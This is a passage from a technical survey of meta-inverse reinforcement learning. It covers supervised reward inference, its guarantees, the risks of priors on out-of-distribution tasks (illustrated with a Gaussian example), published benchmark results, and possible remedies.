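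Suppose a faulty navigation app sends most drivers who want to avoid tolls along toll road C. From a trip along C, maximum entropy IRL would infer that the driver doesn't mind tolls. A network trained on trips by drivers with known preferences would learn that drivers who take C in this city usually want to avoid tolls.

The data for each training task contain demonstrations and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. These states need not appear in the demonstrations. One network encodes each demonstration, another combines the encodings into a description of the task, and a third uses this description to predict the reward of a given state. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions. The method uses no classifier, policy or planning until it has learned the reward.

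At meta-test, the networks process the new behaviour once to predict a reward, and the researcher trains a policy on that reward. The reward stays fixed while the policy learns, so it must be able to train a policy from scratch, which many adversarial rewards cannot do.

### What the guarantee says

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, policies trained on the predicted reward approach the highest expected return achievable given the observed behaviour.

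The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. With enough data and a suitable network, training converges to this average in every state.

Second, planning with the average reward is optimal when the true reward is uncertain. The return is a sum of rewards, so for any policy,

E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t)] = Σ γᵗ E[R(s_t)].

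Third, small errors in the predicted reward cause only small losses in return. If the predicted reward is wrong by at most δ in every state, the return of any policy is wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ). Choosing a policy with the predicted reward can therefore reduce the return by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which is 20δ for the γ = 0.9 used in the experiments.

Averaging uses uncertainty better than PEMIRL's single draw. Suppose a driver is thrifty with probability 90% and hurried otherwise, route A is closed, and toll road C is worth 4 less than free route B to a thrifty driver but 1 more to a hurried one. The average difference is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 1 = −3.5, so the planner chooses B. But the average depends on the scale of the labels. If C is worth 40 more to a hurried driver, the average difference becomes +0.4 and the planner chooses C, even though the driver is probably thrifty. That choice is right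 only if the labels measure both drivers' preferences in the same units.

The guarantee requires that returns are bounded, that the true reward is continuous, and that the sets of states and actions are closed and bounded or meet an equivalent condition. The network must be able to represent the average reward, and training must find the best possible parameters. The labelled states must cover the whole state space. The new behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the training behaviour, so a network trained on drivers with the faulty app would infer the wrong reward for drivers without it.

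The theorem also gives no rate, so it doesn't show how many tasks are enough. The best achievable return may also be low. If the behaviour carries no information about the goal, the method outputs the average reward of the training tasks.

### Gestures and misleading demonstrations

In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to either reach a point or pick up an object and place it at a point. The standard training set had 1,280 tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states, for a total of 12.8 million reward labels. The score is 1 at the goal, 0 at the starting distance from it, and negative if the agent moves farther away, averaged over the episode.

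In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where the object should go, without touching the object. The method inferred a reward from 100 such gestures per task, and new policies trained on that reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. GAIL, AIRL and behavioural cloning scored zero or less. They had no training tasks from which to learn what a gesture meant, so the comparison shows the benefit of the labelled data but not whether the new algorithm uses such data better than other algorithms would.

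A harder set of demonstrations circled around the mirror image of the goal, and each task came with ten of them. These are the scores for different amounts of training data:

| Training tasks | Labels per task | Total labels | Reaching | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 320,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 128,000 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
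| 1,280 | 10,000 | 12.8 million | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | – | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The number of tasks mattered more than the number of labels. On both problems, 128,000 labels spread over 1,280 tasks gave better results than 800,000 labels spread over 80 tasks. MPG stopped improving at about four tasks, but it could train in the new task while learning its reward, whereas supervised inference has to infer the new reward from the recordings alone.

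The method also worked with single demonstrations. When the arm always reached for a point displaced from the goal in a consistent way, with no randomness, one demonstration was enough to produce nearly optimal policies, because the network could learn to correct for the displacement. When 87% of the steps in the demonstrations aimed at random points, the method did well with one demonstration and better with more.

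Most failures occurred because the labelled states left some regions uncovered. The predicted reward was sometimes too high in those regions, and the policy learned to go there instead of to the goal. A small average error does not prevent this, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the states where the reward is most overestimated. Pick-and-place was especially vulnerable because its reward combines precise guidance for grasping with a large, sudden bonus for success, and the network tended to fit the guidance poorly in order to fit the bonus. The sudden bonus also breaks the theorem's continuity condition, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover this task.

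Predicting something simpler than a reward function often worked better. Schwarzer and colleagues trained the same kind of network to output the goal's coordinates, which they gave to a scripted policy. With 80 training tasks, this scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.76 on pick-and-place. A version that predicted the right action in each state also beat reward prediction on pick-and-place with 80 tasks. A policy can exploit errors in a predicted reward, whereas errors in a predicted action do limited damage. However, goal coordinates are useful only if the task is already known to be defined by a goal position. Predicted actions become wrong if the dynamics change, although the experiments did not change the dynamics.

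Another experiment, in 14×14 gridworlds, compared the method with earlier work on biased demonstrators. These included agents that plan only a few steps ahead and agents that misjudge the chance of success. The new method recovered nearly all the available reward for every type, and did at least as well as an earlier method that first learns a model of the demonstrator and then inverts it. But the learner here sees the demonstrator's complete policy, with its action probabilities in every cell, so the experiment shows that the method tolerates bias but doesn't show whether it can learn from a few demonstrations.

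Schwarzer and colleagues took the rewards for their 1,280 tasks from the simulator, but few real applications have that many tasks with known rewards. They name estimating rewards from sparse ratings or comparisons as an open problem.

### Using a pre-trained model as the prior

A general-purpose model might make a special set of training tasks unnecessary. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, to judge from images how well a robot is doing a task described in words. Its method, Demo2Reward, uses a few demonstrations to improve the wording of the task description without changing the model's weights. It does this before policy learning starts, so the reward does not depend on the learner, unlike in SMILe and MPG.

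The improved descriptions led to better policies across simulated benchmarks and in an experiment with a real robot. With so few demonstrations, however, the descriptions could overfit to the visual conditions shown and give poor rewards if those conditions change before the policy is trained. Demo2Reward also needs a person to state the goal in an initial instruction, which the demonstrations then refine. Inferring the description from the demonstrations alone remains future work.

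## When the new task is unlike the training tasks

Meta-IRL methods assume that a new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* also rules out asking for more demonstrations. But a home robot has to learn whatever its owner shows it, which may be an out-of-distribution task, one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. The prior learned from the training tasks can then lead to a worse reward than the demonstrations alone would have.

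### How far off a prior can be

Suppose the reward has one unknown weight, such as how much a driver dislikes tolls. The prior for this weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². Each demonstration gives a noisy measurement of the weight, with noise variance σ², and x̄ is the average of n measurements. The estimate that combines prior and data is

w x̄, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

If the true weight is a distance d from the prior mean, the expected squared error of this estimate is

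(1 − w)² d² + w² σ²/n.

The first term is the error from pulling the estimate toward the prior mean, and the second is the remaining error from noise. Without the prior, the estimate is x̄ and its error is σ²/n.

If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4, then w is 0.2 with one demonstration, so the estimate moves only a fifth of the way from the prior mean to the measurement. With 16 demonstrations, w rises to 0.8.

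| Demonstrations | Distance from prior mean | Error with the prior | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 16.16 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 5 | 1.16 | 0.25 |

For the nearby task, the prior makes one demonstration worth about twelve. For the distant task, it makes the error four times as large.

The prior helps when (1 − w)² d² + w² σ²/n is less than σ²/n. Collecting the noise terms on the right and dividing by (1 − w)² gives d² < (σ²/n)(1 + w)/(1 − w), and substituting the formula for w turns this into

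d² < 2τ² + σ²/n.

With one demonstration, the prior helps up to a distance of 2.45 (d² = 6). With 16, it helps up to a distance of 1.5 (d² = 2.25). More demonstrations therefore narrow the range in which the prior helps, but they also reduce the harm outside that range. At distance 5, the prior adds 12.16 to the error with one demonstration and 0.91 with 16. Even so, getting the error down to 1 at that distance takes 18 demonstrations with the prior and only 4 without it.

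### Five kinds of mismatch

The calculation covers a new task whose reward weights lie outside the training range, such as running at speed 5 after training on speeds from 0 to 3. MandRIL's starting point is then too far from the right reward, but further gradient steps can still reach it. A context variable is less flexible, because PEMIRL's inference network has to output a value it never produced in training, and the reward network has to map that value to the right reward. If the variable has a fixed set of values, as in the mean field version, the network can only assign the new demonstrator to a type from training. It would classify a driver who takes an hour's detour to avoid a toll as an ordinary thrifty driver. An encoder that turns demonstrations into input for a reward model has the same weakness, because its weights do not change at meta-test.

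Unseen objects are a problem if the network's features do not distinguish them from familiar ones. Gradient steps can change those features, which may be why MandRIL still beat its alternatives on unseen sprites. With fixed weights, if the reward network responds to a new obstacle exactly as it does to grass for every value of the context variable, no inferred value will make the agent avoid the obstacle. The encoder may also fail to identify which object the demonstrator was approaching.

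In the tests with the shifted barrier and the disabled ant, the dynamics changed after the demonstration, so the context variable could still be correct, and success depended on whether the reward suited the new dynamics. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, guaranteeing that a learned reward works under new transition laws requires identifying the true reward up to a constant. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL identifies it only up to shaping, and even that may fail when the expert obeys safety constraints.

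If the dynamics had already changed when the demonstration was recorded, the inference itself can be wrong. Suppose route B was closed on the day a driver took route A. An inference network trained while both routes were open would treat the trip as evidence that the driver prefers A to B. MandRIL could allow for the closure because it plans with the transition probabilities of the environment it is given, whereas PEMIRL's inference network receives only the trajectory.

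A new task may also belong to a different family, such as opening a drawer after training on pushing. The starting point may still supply useful visual features, but meta-training has not prepared it to adapt in the right direction. The context variable may have no value that corresponds to the new goal, and the encoder may discard the details that define that goal.

The best recent evidence on task families comes from meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent observes rewards in the new task and needs no demonstration. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested MetaBFM on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. When only the hidden details of a single skill varied, MetaBFM performed almost perfectly on six tasks. It also matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on 45 training tasks, but failed to generalise to the five tasks held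 out from training.

In the same experiments, the researchers gave all 50 environments a new reward for reaching a hidden target. The targets were states the robot had already visited while exploring. One of MetaBFM's ways of inferring the task adapted to this reward and kept improving well past the adaptation horizon used in training, while two others stayed near chance. That method could therefore handle an unfamiliar reward when it called for familiar movements.

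In the last kind of mismatch, the demonstrator behaves unlike the training experts. This affects all three parts, because each depends on a link between rewards and behaviour. For example, a network that has learned to correct for a consistent bias, as in the experiments of Schwarzer and colleagues, would infer the wrong reward from a person without that bias.

### Measured harm from related tasks

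Published meta-IRL experiments rarely measure how performance changes as new tasks become less similar to the training tasks, but they do show that data from related tasks can hurt. Xu and colleagues found that average-gradient pre-training hurt performance in both SpriteWorld and the furnished houses. Compared with learning from scratch, it lowered success on pick-and-place tasks from 42.4% to 37.3% in familiar houses and from 48.1% to 38.3% in new ones. The loss was nearly twice as large in the new houses, although these results come from only three random seeds.

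*Generalize and Guide* contains a similar comparison for policies. Behavioural cloning from the new task's demonstrations alone solved 53.6% of the maze episodes, while a version that took a demonstration as input and also trained on other tasks solved 15.4%. On drawer opening, cloning alone solved 30.5% and the version trained on other tasks solved 57.2%. The two versions also differ in architecture, so the other tasks' data may not explain the whole difference. Still, the maze result suggests that even tasks from the same benchmark can be a poor source for a prior.

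Some work on meta-reinforcement learning tests unfamiliar tasks more deliberately. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) evaluates policies on a task distribution that differs entirely from the training distribution. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes methods that learn from recorded data and compares their performance on familiar and out-of-distribution tasks. An earlier method, CORRO, performed adequately on the familiar tasks and much worse on the others. The paper's own method reached high returns within its first episode on an out-of-distribution task. The paper attributes this to cautious value estimates and practice in a learned model of the environment. These methods learn from rewards in the new task, so their results do not transfer directly to meta-IRL.

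### What theory guarantees

Liu and Zhu provide the main theoretical result for meta-IRL. Their 2024 paper on inferring rewards and constraints bounds the error on an arbitrary new task by its distance from the training tasks. They measure this distance by behaviour, because rewards that differ only in scale can define the same task. Let μ(s, a) be the share of an expert's discounted visits that go to state-action pair (s, a). The distance between two tasks is

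d(μ₁, μ₂) = Σ |μ₁(s, a) − μ₂(s, a)|,

with an integral in place of the sum when states are continuous. It ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for behaviour with nothing in common. The bound is

(loss after adaptation) − (lowest possible loss) ≤ ε + C × (average distance to the training tasks + distance to their average behaviour).

Here ε is how far the learned priors are from the best ones on the training tasks, and C is a constant. If the true and learned rewards and costs are linear, a bound of the same form applies to the difference between the expert's true return and the learner's.

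The result requires all tasks to share states, actions and dynamics. The reward and cost functions and their first four derivatives with respect to the parameters must be bounded. The networks in the experiments use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, so they do not strictly meet this condition. The bound also assumes nearly optimal priors, but the convergence proof guarantees only a stationary point. For a stationary point, Liu and Zhu bound the gradient of the new task's loss, but this gradient can be small even if the loss is not.

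A new task can have a large bound even if it is identical to a training task. Suppose meta-training covers one driver who always takes route A and another who always takes C, and the new driver always takes A. The new driver's average distance to the training tasks is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The training drivers' average behaviour is half A and half C, which is also at distance 1 from the new driver. The two distances add up to 2, half of the largest possible total. Variety in the training tasks weakens the guarantee here, even though it can make a prior more useful.

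The distance can also be as large for a nearby task as for a remote one. If robots hold their target speeds exactly, a robot running at 1.0 shares no states with one running at 1.1, so their distance is 2, the same as between speeds of 1.0 and 3.0. The states of noisy experts would overlap a little, but the bound still gives no practical way to decide whether a new speed is too far from the training range.

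The bound also contains no term for the number of demonstrations of the new task. In the proof, Liu and Zhu replace the reward adapted to a few demonstrations with one adapted to the expert's exact average behaviour. They treat the expected losses of the two rewards as equal, but these generally differ when the loss is curved. In the Gaussian example, this replacement would drop the noise term, which adds 0.16 to the error with one demonstration.

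*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds for cases where the training and test distributions differ, and where the training tasks cover a broader range than the test tasks. It also relates these bounds to how far the resulting policy is from optimal. Its learner gathers data by acting and observing rewards, so the bounds do not account for errors in interpreting a demonstration.

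### How hard the published tests are

Liu and Zhu tested their method on drone navigation and three simulated robots. Each experiment had 50 training tasks and 10 test tasks, with one demonstration per test task. The robots had to hold a target speed while obeying a limit, such as keeping the body below a certain height. The table gives success rates for the drone and returns for the robots:

| | Learned priors | From scratch | Pre-trained | MandRIL, reward only | Expert |
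|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 96% | 62% | 71% | 45% | 100% |
| Swimmer | 323 | 76 | 199 | 114 | 376 |
| HalfCheetah | 229 | 61 | 157 | 108 | 264 |
| Walker | 712 | 145 | 312 | 166 | 752 |

The learned priors helped a great deal. On the drone, however, MandRIL did worse than a constrained model that learned from scratch, because it had no separate way to represent constraints. It collided with obstacles in 33% of runs. On the three robots, MandRIL still beat learning from scratch.

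However, these experiments do not test whether error grows with distance in the way the bound suggests, because the new tasks came from the same ranges as the training tasks. The target speeds lay between 0.5 and 3.5, so with 50 randomly chosen training speeds, a new speed would be about 0.03 from the nearest one. The robot earned a reward anywhere in a band 0.3 wide, so a learner that copied the nearest training task's speed reward would get about 90% of the band right. The drone's goals were squares one unit wide with centres in a 6-by-1 strip, which puts a new goal about 0.2 from the nearest training goal. The limits and obstacles also varied, so copying would not solve the whole problem.

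SMILe's test speeds and the unseen sprites in SpriteWorld were also close to the training tasks. The tasks in *Generalize and Guide* are more varied, but they don't show how well meta-IRL handles unfamiliar tasks, because PEMIRL's low scores there are partly due to the limited training budget.

### Simulated experts and real people

Although meta-IRL is meant to save people's time, most experts in these experiments are programs. Yu and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning on the true reward, which the IRL methods then had to infer. Using a known reward lets researchers measure success, but it also means the expert pursues exactly the kind of objective the method assumes.

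Liu and Zhu recorded a physical drone with a motion-capture system. They trained the method and counted successes and collisions in a simulator, then ran successful policies on the real drone. They argue that the gap between simulator and drone was small because the actions were only directions of movement. The experiment is good evidence that the resulting paths can work on a real machine, but it does not test inference from a person's mistakes or gestures.

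The savings in demonstrations also apply only to the new task. For each training task, Liu and Zhu used one demonstration to adapt the model and 50 or 64 more to evaluate it, for a total of 2,550 demonstrations for the drone and 3,250 for each simulated robot. A program can produce these easily. If people had to supply them, learning the prior would reduce their total work only after many new tasks.

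People also differ from simulated experts in ways that a little random noise does not capture. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that people plan badly, make errors in execution and use gestures, often all at once. They cite a result by Skalse and Abate (2022) that, even with unlimited data, the standard noisy-expert model leads to the correct optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions most often. They also cite Hong and colleagues (2023), who showed that with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward parameters.

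The experiments with rehabilitation patients, human kitchen demonstrations and Arctic voyages used people's behaviour, but none directly tested whether a method can infer a new person's reward from one demonstration. Researchers could test this by meta-training on some people's demonstrations, inferring a reward from one demonstration by someone new, and asking that person to judge the resulting behaviour.

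### Possible remedies

One way to rely less on the prior is to take more adaptation steps. In new houses, MandRIL's starting reward completed 4.3% of pick-and-place tasks before adaptation and 56.3% after it, so most of the success depended on adapting. However, the gains that Xu and colleagues saw with up to 20 steps came on tasks that resembled the training tasks, and extra steps have a cost when demonstrations are noisy. Suppose each step in the Gaussian example moves the estimate a fifth of the remaining way toward a single measurement:

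| Steps | Error at distance 0.5 | Error at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 16.16 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 4.49 |
| 20 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

Twenty steps eliminate almost all the harm from the misplaced prior, but also nearly all of its benefit for the nearby task. The right number of steps depends on how unusual the new task is, which the learner doesn't know in advance. Methods that keep their weights fixed at meta-test take no such steps unless someone modifies them to allow fine-tuning.

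Tracking uncertainty could help the learner recognize a task unlike the training tasks, but only if the prior allows for such tasks. With one demonstration in the Gaussian example, the standard deviation after combining prior and data is 0.89, whatever the measurement is. If the true weight and the measurement are both 5, the estimate is 1. The true weight is then 4.5 standard deviations from the estimate, so the learner's stated uncertainty is far too small.

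A prior with heavier tails does better. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the weight comes from a wider Gaussian with variance 100. A single measurement of 5 then gives an estimate of about 1.8 instead of 1. If 16 measurements average 5, the estimate is 4.98 instead of 4, because the data make the narrow prior very implausible. This remedy is largely untested in meta-IRL.

The learner can also check whether the demonstrations are unlikely under the prior. In the original Gaussian example, one measurement should have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. A test that flags the most extreme 5% of measurements would detect a task at distance 5 about 62% of the time with one demonstration, and almost always with 16. The check is therefore less reliable with few demonstrations, which is also when the prior has the most influence on the inferred reward.

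A more direct check is to also learn a reward from scratch and see which of the two rewards better predicts held-out demonstrations. This could have revealed the harm from average-gradient pre-training in the houses. But the comparison is unreliable with only two demonstrations, one for learning and one for checking. In the Gaussian example, it correctly rejects the prior about 80% of the time at distance 5, but also wrongly rejects it about a third of the time when the task is exactly at the prior mean.

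More demonstrations make all these checks more reliable and can reduce the need for a prior, as they did in SpriteWorld. *Generalize and Guide* also reports that its method lost its clear advantage over traditional methods when demonstrations were plentiful.

Which demonstrations the learner asks for also matters. For the driver who takes route A on 90% of trips, only one ordinary trip in ten helps to compare B with C. Every trip made while A is closed helps, so one such trip gives about as much information for that comparison as ten ordinary ones.

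Extra demonstrations do not correct a demonstrator's consistent bias. Suppose the true weight is 0.5 above the prior mean, but the demonstrator's behaviour makes it look 2 higher than it is. With the Gaussian prior, the expected squared error is 0.16 after one demonstration and 2.41 after 16, because the additional data pulls the estimate toward the wrong value. Correcting the bias requires outside information about the person's behaviour, such as the known rewards used in supervised reward inference.
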